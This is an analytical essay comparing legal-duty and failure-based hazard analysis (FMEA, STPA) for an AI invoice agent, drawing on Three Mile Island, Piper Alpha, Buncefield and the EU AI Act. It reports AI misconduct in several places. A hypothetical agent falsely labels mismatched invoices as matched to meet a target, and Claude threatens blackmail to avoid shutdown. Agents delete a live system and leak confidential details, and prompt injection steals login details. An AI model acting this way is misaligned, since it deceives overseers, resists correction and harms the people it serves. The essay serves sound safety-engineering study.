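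The same thing can happen with an invoice. Suppose the agent is instructed to resend a payment if no confirmation arrives within a minute, and the bank promises to confirm within five. If the bank takes two minutes, the agent resends the payment and the bank pays twice, although both did what they were supposed to do. An analyst using FMEA might miss this, because a confirmation after two minutes is not a failure of the bank interface. With STPA, she asks when the command "pay" would be unsafe, and one answer is when an earlier payment is still going through. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the same argument about AI systems in general. It adds that commands given at the wrong time or for the wrong duration may be especially hard to deal with when an AI system acts faster than the people controlling it.

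Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison so far, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They helped develop the method and they teach it, so independent comparisons, such as those made in nuclear power, are better evidence.

### A failure-derived list for the invoice agent

Applied to the agent's most consequential command, "pay", STPA gives these entries:

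| How "pay" can be unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Absent when needed | The agent leaves a valid invoice unpaid | H2 |
| Given when it should not be | The agent pays an invoice that does not match the purchase order | H1 |
| Given when it should not be | The agent pays a matching invoice twice | H1 |
| Wrong time or order | The agent pays before the goods have arrived | H1 |
| Wrong time or order | The agent pays a large invoice early, just before payday, and leaves too little for wages | H3 |
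| Wrong duration | Does not apply to a single payment | None |

The agent also marks invoices as matched, and this command can be unsafe even without an attacker or a fault. Suppose the finance manager has told the agent to clear 95% of invoices within two days. An invoice arrives for €1,020 against an order for €1,000, perhaps because the supplier has added a delivery charge. Asking the supplier could take a week, but if the agent marks the invoice as matched, it can pay at once and stay on target. The manager sees a high rate of matched invoices in the log and concludes that the agent is doing well.

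Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, distinguishes incompetence, where a model fails at something people want, from competence, where it succeeds at something they don't want. This hazard belongs to the second kind. An engineer who attributed it to misreading might buy a model that reads invoices better, and that model could mark the same invoice as matched for the same reason. In the loss scenario, the target rewards speed and the manager's only information about accuracy is a label that the agent itself writes, so someone else needs to check a sample of the invoices.

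FMEA adds rows for the parts that supply the agent with information. As before, the scores are invented.

| Part | Failure mode and cause | Effect | Severity × occurrence × detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory file | A note is wrong because the agent generalised from one invoice | The agent mishandles later invoices from that supplier | 6 × 4 × 8 = 192 |
| Memory file | A note about a dispute is missing because the agent shortened the file | The agent pays a bill that the finance staff are disputing | 5 × 3 × 6 = 90 |
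| Email input | The agent follows instructions in an outsider's message | Money or data goes to the outsider | 9 × 3 × 5 = 135 |
| Email input | A spam filter removes an invoice | The invoice goes unpaid | 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 |

The last row leads to an unpaid invoice, which is already on the list, so the row can be merged with that entry. This leaves nine hazards to compare with the eight on the duty-derived list.

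| Where the hazard appears | Number | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Both lists | 3 | Valid invoice left unpaid; non-matching invoice paid; outsider's email steers the agent |
| Duty-derived list only | 5 | Emails taken for a person's; one supplier's details disclosed to another; personal details kept indefinitely; details reused for an unrelated task; takeover through a software flaw |
| Failure-derived list only | 6 | Invoice paid twice; payment before delivery; account left short; invoice falsely marked as matched; wrong note in memory; missing note in memory |

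These counts are illustrative. The last row would have only five entries if the analyst treated a false "matched" label as another way of paying a non-matching invoice, and analysing more commands would add entries.

The reasons for the gaps are more informative than the counts. The engineer would probably find the disclosure of a supplier's details if she also analysed the command to send an email, and the software flaw if she applied FMEA to the software. The other three hazards in the middle row are harder to find because an agent can process every invoice correctly and still keep personal data too long, reuse that data or let people mistake the agent for a human. She would notice these problems only if she had included privacy and honesty towards suppliers among the losses, and checking the law is a good way to remember to include them.

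The duty-derived list misses most of the hazards in the last row because the agent can follow the company's payment rule and still cause them. An invoice can match its purchase order even if the goods have not arrived or the agent has already paid that invoice. The company could write a rule against each of these hazards, but somebody would have to identify the hazard first.

### What happened when researchers tried these methods on AI

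Rismani and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers about FMEA and STPA for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022). According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), the survey showed that both methods could help in principle, but left it unclear whether anyone had used them in practice.

The team then tried both methods on a product that generates images from text. They held workshops with 15 artists, interviewed eight people who develop or evaluate such models, and analysed three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with safety filters, and using the product to plan a film. They listed 47 failure modes with FMEA (22, 14 and 11 for the three stages) and 47 unsafe control actions with STPA (22, 16 and 9). Neither list was meant to be exhaustive, so the equal totals don't show that the methods are equally good.

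Both methods revealed a problem that the team had not seen discussed elsewhere. A filter that removes non-English text from the training data might also remove new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups, and artists from those groups might then find the product less useful. STPA also identified two problems between teams that an engineer testing only the model would not have found. The people responsible for safety might send their filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them, and the product team might never see what the output filter was catching.

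The six analyses took the lead researcher 10 to 12 hours each, or 60 to 72 hours in total, not counting the workshops and interviews. That is little time for a commercial product, but the analyses were only demonstrations, and nobody on the team had ten years' experience in safety engineering.

A more recent study, *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026), examines a system closer to the invoice agent. It adapts STPA to an agent that resolves calendar clashes and can list events, change them and send emails. In its example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues, telling them why. Nobody has attacked the agent, and listing events and sending emails are both part of its normal work.

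Doshi and colleagues listed the people affected and what each of them values, then turned each value into a loss. The user values privacy, for instance, so one loss is a leak of private information. This is much like reversing a legal duty, but it also works for things that no law protects. They used the losses to derive rules that software outside the agent could enforce, such as blocking any email that contains details private to someone other than the recipient. They then checked the rules on a formal model of the system. The checking program quickly found leaks when the rules were absent, but once they were added it found no violations in any of the sequences it examined, up to a fixed length.

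This result is stronger than a hazard list usually gives, but it applies only to the formal model. The team had not yet built the software to enforce the rules on a working agent. They also limited the approach to agents with a narrow task, because it is hard to state precise safety requirements for an agent that can do almost anything. The invoice agent's task is probably narrow enough.

Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, used a version of FMEA to sort problems in an agent that was already running. The agent did audit work on bundles of financial documents, some of which contained errors the team had planted. Over 220 runs, the team could not distinguish these bundles from the clean ones, because defects in the connections between the agent's stages hid the difference. A company that tested its invoice agent by planting wrong amounts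 could have the same problem, and would then learn little from the test until it fixed the connections.

The team sorted their monitors' findings by severity. They sent 243 to people and left 10,210 less serious ones to automatic tracking, which cut the number for human review by a factor of 43. The documents were synthetic and the team knew about the agent's defects beforehand, so a real company should not expect the same ratio.

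The work grows quickly with the size of the system. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a system with 20 control actions can have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. That is a fixed 16 scenarios per control action, so the growth is linear, although the paper calls it potentially exponential. At that rate, the invoice agent and its manager, with about seven control actions in total, would have up to 112 scenarios. One analyst could manage that, but would have to redo part of the work whenever the agent got a new tool.

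Language models can draft these analyses, but engineers still have to check them. Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite two earlier attempts at STPA in which at most about half of the output was correct. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reports that language models give inconsistent scores for severity, occurrence and detection. An AI tool for hazard analysis can also fail. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), the developers of such a tool applied STPA to the tool itself and derived 29 principles, 21 for the analyses the tool writes and eight for the machinery around it.

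### The limits of the system model

A failure-derived list covers only what is in the analyst's model of the system, and Rismani and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own work. They also found it hard to divide the image model into parts or to draw it as a control structure, so they analysed what surrounded it. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts working from the same documents to produce different control structures and hazards. In their view, the methods make an analyst's judgements visible so that others can question them.

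Two of NASA's ground rules for fault trees deliberately leave out possible causes of failure, and both matter for agents. The first excludes conditions that the system was not designed for. The second excludes "human errors of commission", in which a person does something unforeseen, because the possibilities are almost unlimited. An agent that can choose its own actions raises the same difficulty, but an analyst who also applied the second rule to the agent would exclude many of the hazards that set it apart from ordinary software.

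The four types of unsafe control action don't solve this problem, because they cover only the commands on the diagram. The control structure for the invoice agent shows the purchase order database as a source of information. If the agent's access also lets it edit the records, it could make an invoice match by changing the purchase order, and a person who later compared the two documents would find nothing wrong. An analyst might find this hazard by asking how a purchase order could become incorrect. But her diagram doesn't include "edit the purchase order" as one of the agent's commands, so she would never check the four ways it could be unsafe.

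## What accidents in older industries showed about each method

We can test the two methods against a real accident in nuclear power, which we couldn't do with the imaginary invoice agent. Before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American regulators had a list of events that every reactor had to withstand, and a team of engineers had separately modelled how reactors could fail.

### The accidents a reactor had to withstand

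Early reactor designers had no reliable way to calculate how likely an accident was. Instead, they thought up events that seemed "credible" and could lead to damaged fuel and a large release of radiation, according to *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The regulator, then the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), required every design to include safety features that could cope with these events, which engineers call design-basis accidents. Examples include a major break in the vessel or pipes that hold the coolant, the ejection of a control rod, and the stoppage of a main coolant pump. Losing the outside electricity supply counted as credible, but a meteor strike did not.

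An analyst could derive a list of specific hazards from these reactor licensing rules, which she could not do from the AI Act's accuracy requirement. But engineers had chosen those hazards by thinking about how reactors fail, so the rules preserved an earlier failure analysis, including their opinions about which failures deserved attention. The engineers focused mostly on a sudden break in a large coolant pipe.

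### The Reactor Safety Study

Engineers had tried to replace these opinions with calculations since 1953, when a statistician at General Electric proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes. Analysts would study each link separately and then combine the results. Within eight months the company concluded that it could not get realistic probabilities. Its staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure, and the statisticians didn't know the reactors.

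In the mid-1960s, a contractor estimated the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident at between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) said the estimates were too low largely because they overlooked common causes, such as bad maintenance that disables two pumps at once. Overlooking common causes would also make a second language model look like a much better safeguard against forged invoices than it is, because the same forgery could fool both models.

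The AEC began a far larger study in 1972. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led it with Saul Levine of the AEC, and more than 50 people worked on it over three years. The NRC published the final report, known as WASH-1400, in October 1975. The team studied two reactors. They tried to identify every accident sequence that mattered, used fault trees to estimate how often each would occur, and worked out how much radiation would escape. They produced a failure-derived list with a probability and a consequence for each entry.

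WASH-1400 found that large pipe breaks mattered less than people had thought, and small leaks much more. After a large break, reactor pressure drops at once, so automatic systems can flood the core with high-volume, low-pressure pumps. During a small leak, the pressure stays high, so the core needs different pumps that deliver less water, and operators have to manage the response.

WASH-1400 also drew attention to the hazard of a plant losing all alternating-current power. The NRC did not issue a rule on this until 1988, so for thirteen years an analyst could have found the hazard in the study but would have found no rule that addressed it.

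Critics attacked the report's numbers, and the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In 1978 the group praised the use of fault trees but said the team had understated its uncertainties and had not dealt properly with earthquakes, fires and human error. The team had also considered only plants running at full power. According to *The Reactor Safety Study*, by the NRC historian Thomas Wellock, some AEC officials had wanted the study to prove that reactors were safe, and the study's summary presented low accident probabilities with more confidence than the data allowed. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

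### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, pumps stopped in the secondary cooling circuit of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The backup pumps did not work because of an unauthorised maintenance procedure. As pressure rose in the reactor, a relief valve opened as designed, but then stuck open and let coolant escape.

In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a valve stuck open and let coolant escape from the reactor. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Coolant escaped for more than two hours. The operators also turned off pumps that the reactor needed, and part of the core melted. The radiation released did not give people outside the plant a significant dose.

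The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the NRC had concentrated on large breaks in its licensing reviews and paid too little attention to leaks of this size. It suggested that this focus may also have affected the design of the control room. Operators have little time to act after a large break, so designers focused on large breaks had less reason to ask what operators would need to see during a slow leak. The Commission noted that the instruments displayed pressure and temperature but did not directly indicate that the combination meant the cooling water was turning into steam.

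According to GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), a review by the US Congress's auditors, the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies behind the accident for some time but considered most of them unimportant because of its strategy for licensing reactors. The official list thus influenced how seriously the regulator took hazards that were not on it.

WASH-1400 did better, identifying both small leaks and operator error as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. But Bartel points out that it had no sequence in which operators misread a meter and turned off pumps they needed. The reactor at Three Mile Island was also a different design from the two in the study. Identifying the right kind of accident, but not the exact sequence of events, is probably as much as anyone can expect from this method.

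Robert Budnitz, who served on the Lewis group, said forty years later that WASH-1400, a study of two American plants, had not missed any important accident sequences, but this is plausible only for accidents that begin inside a plant running at full power. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami disabled the emergency power supply and three reactor cores melted. Because WASH-1400 had mostly left out external events, a better fault tree for the pumps would not have revealed this hazard.

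The accident at Three Mile Island shows that finding a hazard is not enough to prevent an accident. WASH-1400, which warned about small leaks, was published more than three years before the valve stuck open, but operators still could not recognise such a leak from the control room. A single accident cannot show that failure analysis is generally better than reading the rules.

### Digital controls and the choice of method

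Nuclear plants later replaced some of their older controls with digital ones, and engineers found their usual methods of failure analysis worked less well on them. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, compared traditional and newer methods for these systems. Ray Torok, an EPRI project manager, presented the work to a committee that advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which published the transcript as *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013).

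Torok contrasted fault trees, which start from an accident, with FMEA, which starts from a faulty part. An analyst can know how a part fails without knowing what the failure will do to the plant. A check valve, which lets fluid flow in only one direction, can stick in the same way in two places but matter in only one. An engineer who works upwards from every part will therefore spend much of her time on failures unrelated to safety. Torok suggested starting with the accidents and using them to decide which parts to examine closely. He guessed that this might shorten an FMEA of 1,000 pages to 100, though EPRI had not measured the reduction.

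He also argued that faulty software can be safe if other parts of the plant prevent its faults from causing harm. He added that software without faults can be dangerous if its requirements are wrong, as they were for the Mars Polar Lander. Charles Brown, who chaired the meeting, said he had never seen code delivered without errors, no matter how long it was tested, but the systems had worked satisfactorily. Similarly, the invoice agent's occasional misreadings may do little damage if the bank refuses payments above the amount ordered.

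EPRI concluded that no single existing method was adequate for digital systems and suggested combining established ones. Engineers have since combined STPA with fault trees. EPRI's conclusion is more cautious than Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA finds everything the older methods find and more, but the two are compatible because EPRI's comparison also considered whether a method could assess consequences and rank risks. STPA can identify an unsafe command without showing how likely it is, and a plant with a limited budget needs to know both.

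### From detailed rules to safety cases

Britain's offshore oil industry changed in a different way, as the law itself began to require failure analysis. Paterson (2011), in *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore*, traces this change to the drilling rig Sea Gem, which sank in 1965, killing 13 people. At the time, the government only instructed oil companies to follow an industry code of practice. The inquiry recommended detailed rules with legal force, but warned that generalisations about such a complex industry could be "both inapt and dangerous".

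Parliament passed an enabling law in 1971, and officials then took until 1980 to complete 11 sets of regulations. The last set covered the control of wells, and several of the largest North Sea fields were already producing by then. An analyst who derived a hazard list from these regulations in 1979 would have found no specific rules on well control, even though a well had blown out in the Norwegian part of the North Sea in 1977.

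On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform and killed 167 men. A new shift had started a piece of equipment without knowing that maintenance on it was unfinished, and gas escaped and exploded. Two neighbouring platforms that shared pipelines with Piper Alpha kept pumping oil and gas, which fed the fire.

Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, objected to detailed rules because they encouraged companies to concentrate on compliance instead of examining the risks of their own workplace, and because they dealt poorly with dangers that come from components interacting. Evidence at the inquiry indicated that the platform's hazards "were neither understood nor had they been properly evaluated", according to *Quantified Risk Assessment (QRA) the HSE offshore experience*.

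Piper Alpha is weaker evidence about hazard lists than Three Mile Island. The platform already had a permit system to stop people from using equipment under maintenance, but staff often ignored it, so adding "equipment used before repairs are finished" to a list would have changed little. The neighbouring platforms are a better example of a coverage gap, because a rule about the equipment on one platform would not cover hazards from another.

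Regulations that the government introduced in 1992 required the operator of each installation to write a safety case. The operator had to identify every hazard that could cause a major accident, evaluate the risks, and reduce them to the lowest level reasonably practicable. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British safety regulator, had to accept the case before operations could begin. An operator that failed to follow its safety case could be prosecuted. Like Article 9 of the AI Act, these regulations require companies to find hazards but don't list them.

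Paterson considers the approach basically sound but describes problems in using it. Operators had to resubmit their cases every three years, which the HSE came to see as bringing diminishing returns. They also needed outside consultants for much of the numerical analysis. In 2005 the HSE replaced resubmission with a thorough review every five years and required operators to consult their workers. It later advised managers to take charge of risk assessment themselves.

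Inspectors then looked at about 100 installations and found that companies had trouble keeping track of equipment that was defective or overdue for maintenance. Some pipes and valves were deteriorating. A safety case can be accurate when the regulator accepts it and wrong a few years later. The invoice agent's notes on its suppliers can go out of date in the same way.

### Buncefield

A company can also do the required analysis and still leave out the accident that later happens. The EU's Seveso II directive required the operators of the Buncefield oil depot, north of London, to write safety reports. The worst accident they considered credible was a large fire in a pool of spilled fuel.

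On 11 December 2005 a storage tank overflowed. The automatic gauge had failed, and a separate switch for detecting a high fuel level was out of action after a test the day before. More than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded and injured 43 people. Paltrinieri, Cozzani and colleagues (2012) report in *Prevention of atypical accident scenarios* that neither the industry nor the authorities had thought such an explosion possible.

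The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Explosion Mechanism Advisory Group report* says that the board at first accepted the experts' view that the explosion was unprecedented. The board soon learned of other explosions in large clouds of petrol vapour. Paltrinieri and colleagues list seven at similar depots before 2005, beginning with Houston in 1962.

In *Atypical Accident Scenarios*, Paltrinieri, Øien and colleagues (2013) call such events "atypical", meaning that analysts fail to identify them, or leave them out without properly assessing the risk, because the events do not fit their expectations. The researchers found the same pattern in an explosion at a fertiliser factory in Toulouse.

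| Accident | Worst case in the safety report | What happened | Earlier cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toulouse, 2001 | Fire in the ammonium nitrate store | Explosion with 30 deaths and €1.5 billion in damage | Many severe explosions, mostly before the mid-1950s |
| Buncefield, 2005 | Large pool fire | Vapour cloud explosion with 43 injuries and £1 billion in damage | Seven at similar depots since 1962 |

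Both accidents were "unknown knowns", meaning that the information existed but the analysts did not use it. Paltrinieri and colleagues reserve "unknown unknowns" for events with no available record. They developed a procedure called DyPASI for unknown knowns. The analyst does an ordinary hazard analysis, searches accident records and research for events it does not include, decides which are relevant, and adds them with suitable safety measures. For Buncefield, where the team could draw on the accident itself, this added the way petrol breaks into droplets as it falls from the top of an overflowing tank, which helps it spread as vapour. The team also applied DyPASI to a newer technology, pipelines for captured carbon dioxide, using sources such as a study of possible hazards. This added slow leaks, in which the gas collects near the ground because it is heavier than air.

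For unknown unknowns, they propose indicators of how well an organisation is likely to notice trouble, such as the share of past accidents it considers when reviewing its safety report. They conclude that using these indicators would probably have prevented the Buncefield accident. Buncefield is hard to accept as a test, since they chose some of the indicators after studying the accident's causes.

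According to the HSE's *Buncefield Explosion Mechanism Phase 1*, no hazard assessment before the Buncefield accident would have anticipated how severe the explosion was. An analyst who had read the accident records from Houston would have known that the vapour could explode, but would have underestimated the damage.

At Buncefield, as in nuclear licensing, the gap in the hazard list arose when people decided which events were credible. A failure analysis therefore needs to record which events the analyst rejected and why, so that someone who knows about an earlier explosion can object.

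### How far the comparison extends to AI

These industries had advantages that AI developers lack. WASH-1400 could take three years to analyze two reactors because the reactors would change little in that time. A company could replace the model behind its invoice agent several times in the same period. Three Mile Island suggests that some of an analysis would still apply after a model is replaced, since WASH-1400's warning about small leaks applied to a reactor of a different design. An analyst could likewise expect a general description such as "the agent acts on an outdated note" to be more likely to apply to a new model than a detailed sequence of tool calls.

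Reactor engineers could also calculate how pressure and water would behave during a leak. Nobody has comparable equations to predict whether a language model will follow an instruction hidden in an email, so analysts have to rely more on tests. Even in a physical plant, known physics helps only if the analyst applies it to the right event, and the force of the Buncefield explosion surprised specialists too.

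The operators of Buncefield also had more than forty years of similar accidents to learn from, while AI agents have a much shorter history. Paltrinieri and colleagues warn that analysts of new technologies have to depend on rare past events, experiments and theory. But many companies can run the same model at once, so if they share records of its failures, those records could build up faster than records of fuel depot explosions.

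The greatest difference from AI is that pumps and valves do not choose what to do. In a nuclear plant, the operators are the closest equivalent to an AI agent because they interpret incomplete information and decide how to act on it. Human error was one of the things the Lewis group thought WASH-1400 had handled badly. But the operators at Three Mile Island were trying to keep the reactor safe, so the accident does not show whether either kind of list would include a controller with a different goal.

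## What legal texts cover and miss about AI agents

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, before many companies were using AI agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act's duties rest on three assumptions: the provider has a particular use in mind, the product has clear boundaries and stable risks, and each company has a settled role. Agents fit all three poorly. A general office agent has no single use, its memory changes after release, and the company that gives it access to a bank account may know little about the model inside.

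Gardhouse and colleagues test the Act against five problems: unreliable performance, misuse, privacy, equity and human oversight. They consider only the agents to which the Act applies most fully, which are those that count as high-risk and also run on one of the most capable general-purpose models, whose developers have extra duties. The invoice agent is probably not high-risk, so the duties on high-risk systems, including those Gardhouse and colleagues find weak, probably don't apply to its provider.

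### Duties that depend on an intended use

A tool that screens CVs is easy to classify because its provider sells it for that purpose. A general office agent might screen CVs one day and summarise meetings the next, and its provider may not have had either task in mind. A provider could therefore try to stay out of the high-risk category by naming a harmless purpose and ignoring what customers do with the agent.

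Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the European Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer does not exempt the system if those documents also show that a high-risk use is feasible and reasonably foreseeable. If the final guidelines keep this rule, agents will tend to count as high-risk because they are versatile.

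The rule does not cover harmful uses missing from the Act's list. Gardhouse and colleagues open their article with an experiment in which Anthropic had its AI model Claude run a small office shop. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version did better at Anthropic, but at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

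The shop is a better example of the limits of classification than of unreliable performance, which is what they use it to illustrate. Running a vending machine is not a high-risk use, so even a perfect accuracy requirement for high-risk systems would not have applied to it. The main damage was also to the shop's own finances, which Article 9 does not protect.

### Duties written for a finished product

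An assessor needs to know the right answer to judge accuracy. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. No single allocation is correct. Measuring consistency doesn't help much, because assessors usually measure it by checking how accuracy or robustness varies over time.

This objection is weaker for the invoice agent, since a payment is usually either owed or not. But a narrow task doesn't guarantee a useful accuracy score. If the company measured accuracy by counting the invoices the agent marked as matched, the €1,020 invoice for a €1,000 order would count as a success.

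The robustness requirement in Article 15 is more promising. It calls for resilience against errors and faults, including those that arise when a system interacts with people or other systems. Gardhouse and colleagues think this could cover failures between agents, and mention pricing algorithms at German petrol stations that colluded to raise margins. However, the remedies Article 15 names are technical, such as backups and fail-safe plans. For systems that keep learning, it focuses on biased outputs that feed back into later decisions.

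Those remedies work for components that break. In a different Anthropic experiment, Claude had a broad goal in a simulated company, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. It read in the company's emails that managers planned to shut it down and threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the shutdown. Claude understood its goal and no component had failed, so there was nothing for a backup to replace. An analyst deriving hazards from Article 15 could include blackmail under robustness, but probably only if she already knew an agent might attempt it.

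On misuse, the same article lists attacks that providers must guard against, such as poisoned training data. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) object in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* that the list reflects familiar threats and does not fit prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. In one such attack, a web page led Google's Antigravity agent to steal a user's login details and send them to an outside server.

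This objection seems too strong. The list also includes inputs designed to cause a model to "make a mistake", which could easily cover hidden instructions, and the article does not present the list as complete. A better case is an attack spread over many harmless steps. Gardhouse and colleagues imagine a hijacked financial or health adviser that steers a user by stressing some facts and leaving out others. Each conversation would pass a safety filter, and the harm would show only across the whole series.

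Privacy duties are also harder to apply after an agent is released. Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers to manage the data they use to train, validate and test a high-risk system, so it works best when that data exists before release. An agent keeps collecting information as it works. The GDPR still applies, and it requires companies to review their privacy assessments when risks change, but someone has to notice that the agent has begun using data in a new way.

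An agent can also leak information that isn't personal data. In 2025 a start-up's agent told an outsider confidential details of a possible company acquisition, then sent an apology that nobody had approved. An analyst who worked only from privacy law might omit this hazard, although it resembles a personal data leak in almost every other way.

The oversight duty in Article 14, which sounds the most suitable for agents, requires a way for people to stop the system. Gardhouse and Oueslati point out that stopping an agent does not undo what it has done, and that there may be no safe state for it to return to. By their account, Amazon's coding agent Kiro caused a 13-hour regional outage in December 2025 by deleting a live system, which stopping the agent afterwards would not have restored.

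Stopping an agent can also create a hazard. If the finance manager switches off the invoice agent after it sends a payment but before it records it, the agent may find the invoice still marked unpaid when she turns it back on, and pay it again. An engineer using STPA would find this hazard by asking when a stop command could be unsafe, but a reader of Article 14 would probably list only the absence of a stop button.

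### Duties divided among fixed roles

The AI Act distinguishes between the developer of a general-purpose model, the provider that builds a system on it, and the deployer that uses the system. With an agent, each knows something the others need. The model developer knows the model's weaknesses but cannot foresee every set of tools customers will connect to it. The deployer chooses the tools and permissions, but its main duties concerning the system's performance are to monitor it and keep logs. Gardhouse and colleagues find this worrying because the deployer may have more control over the agent than anyone else.

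Lawmakers have partly addressed the problem. Under Article 25 as amended in 2026, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The original provider must then give that company technical documents and access for testing. It must also disclose the system's known limitations and failure modes, which amount to a failure-derived hazard list.

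However, the original provider need not cooperate if it has clearly specified that customers should not adapt the system for high-risk use. This exception matters for general office agents. If a vendor's contract excludes recruitment and a customer still tells the agent to rank job applicants, that instruction alone could make the customer the provider of a high-risk system. The vendor would have no duty to explain how the agent fails. The Act would clearly assign responsibility to the customer, which probably knows less about the agent than the vendor does.

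Equity provides weaker evidence about agents. The Act requires public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that assess creditworthiness or insurance risks to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. An ordinary private employer does not have to make this assessment, whether it uses a hiring agent or a simple CV-scoring program. Gardhouse and colleagues also object that an agent may change after the assessment. This objection is specific to agents, although deployers have to update the assessment when circumstances change. Their other concern, that agents will mostly benefit people who already have money and skills, is about access, so it would not appear on a list of one system's failures.

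### What a thousand governance documents mention

The AI Act is only one law, so conclusions about legal texts in general need a larger sample. CSET's AGORA archive contains laws, regulations, standards and similar documents about AI. MIT researchers worked with CSET to check each document against the 24 risk subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository.

According to CSET, for the October 2025 pilot the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify more than 950 documents. The April 2026 update covered more than 1,000. The team also replaced a five-point scale with a simpler one that distinguishes no, minimal and good coverage. A brief mention counts as minimal. Good coverage requires a clear description of measures against the risk, typically at least a paragraph long.

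In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's updated results, the subdomains that the most documents cover are security weaknesses, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. The fewest documents cover AI welfare, and multi-agent risks rank just above it. The rest of the bottom five are the devaluation of human work, the centralisation of power and environmental harm.

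The high rank of governance failure is doubtful. An earlier page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, warned that the language model handled this category too poorly for its rank to be reliable. The team later specified that a document must describe how governance might fail, not just a governance structure, to count as covering the category. The model still tended to find too much coverage in documents full of governance language.

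### Where misalignment ranks

The subdomain "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" is the closest to misalignment. If it ranked near the top, it would be hard to argue that legal texts overlook the hazard. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives counts for the 684 federal documents in the archive whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026.

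| Risk subdomain | Rank by mentions, out of 24 | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks | 1 | 332 | 73 |
| Governance failure | 2 | 267 | 107 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 3 | 261 | 71 |
| Compromise of privacy | 5 | 184 | 48 |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 9 | 123 | 40 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | Joint 17 | 38 | 10 |
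| Multi-agent risks | 23 | 9 | 1 |
| AI welfare and rights | 24 | 0 | 0 |

About 6% of the documents mention an AI system that pursues its own goals, and about 1% mention multi-agent risks. Among the research and policy frameworks in the MIT Repository, the figures are 49% and 7%. The gap is partly due to the narrow scope of some documents. For example, one of the federal texts is a section of a law on a research fellowship in the National Weather Service and has no reason to discuss misalignment. Comparing how the risks rank is fairer than comparing percentages, because narrow documents lower the percentages for every risk.

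Misalignment ranks 17th, tied with environmental harm and exposure to toxic content. Toxic content is a well-known problem, so the ranking does not prove that lawmakers overlook misalignment because it is new. Documents that mention misalignment also treat it in about as much detail as those that mention privacy treat privacy, with good coverage in 26% of cases for both. For misalignment, though, that is only 10 of 38 documents, so classifying a few differently would change the percentage noticeably.

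Some of the relevant content also appears under "dangerous capabilities", the ninth-ranked subdomain. It includes deception and a model's ability to spread copies of itself, whether the harm comes from a malicious person, a misaligned system or a malfunction. An analyst who searched only for conflicting goals would miss many of these documents. But a text about a dangerous capability may address only the person using it, so not all 123 documents can be counted as covering misalignment.

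The small validation sample matters most for rare risks. If the team had drawn its six test documents at random from a collection like this one, the chance of including at least one that mentions multi-agent risks would have been about 8%, and about 29% for misalignment. Agreement with human reviewers on those six documents is therefore weak evidence of how well the model recognises either risk. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says a systematic validation study is still under way.

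The classification rule may also cause the mapping to undercount the hazards that can be derived from legal duties. A document counts as covering a risk only if it addresses the risk itself. A law that requires a stop button but never mentions an agent resisting shutdown might therefore not count as covering misalignment, although an analyst could derive that hazard from the requirement.

The archive consists mostly of American federal documents in English, so the results are weak evidence about Chinese or European law. It also includes many texts that are not in force. According to the newsletter *Learn By Doing With Steven*, which summarized the April 2026 update, 44% of the documents classified as binding law are enacted, 43% are defunct and 12% are proposals. Hung and colleagues also give a minor document the same weight as a major executive action.

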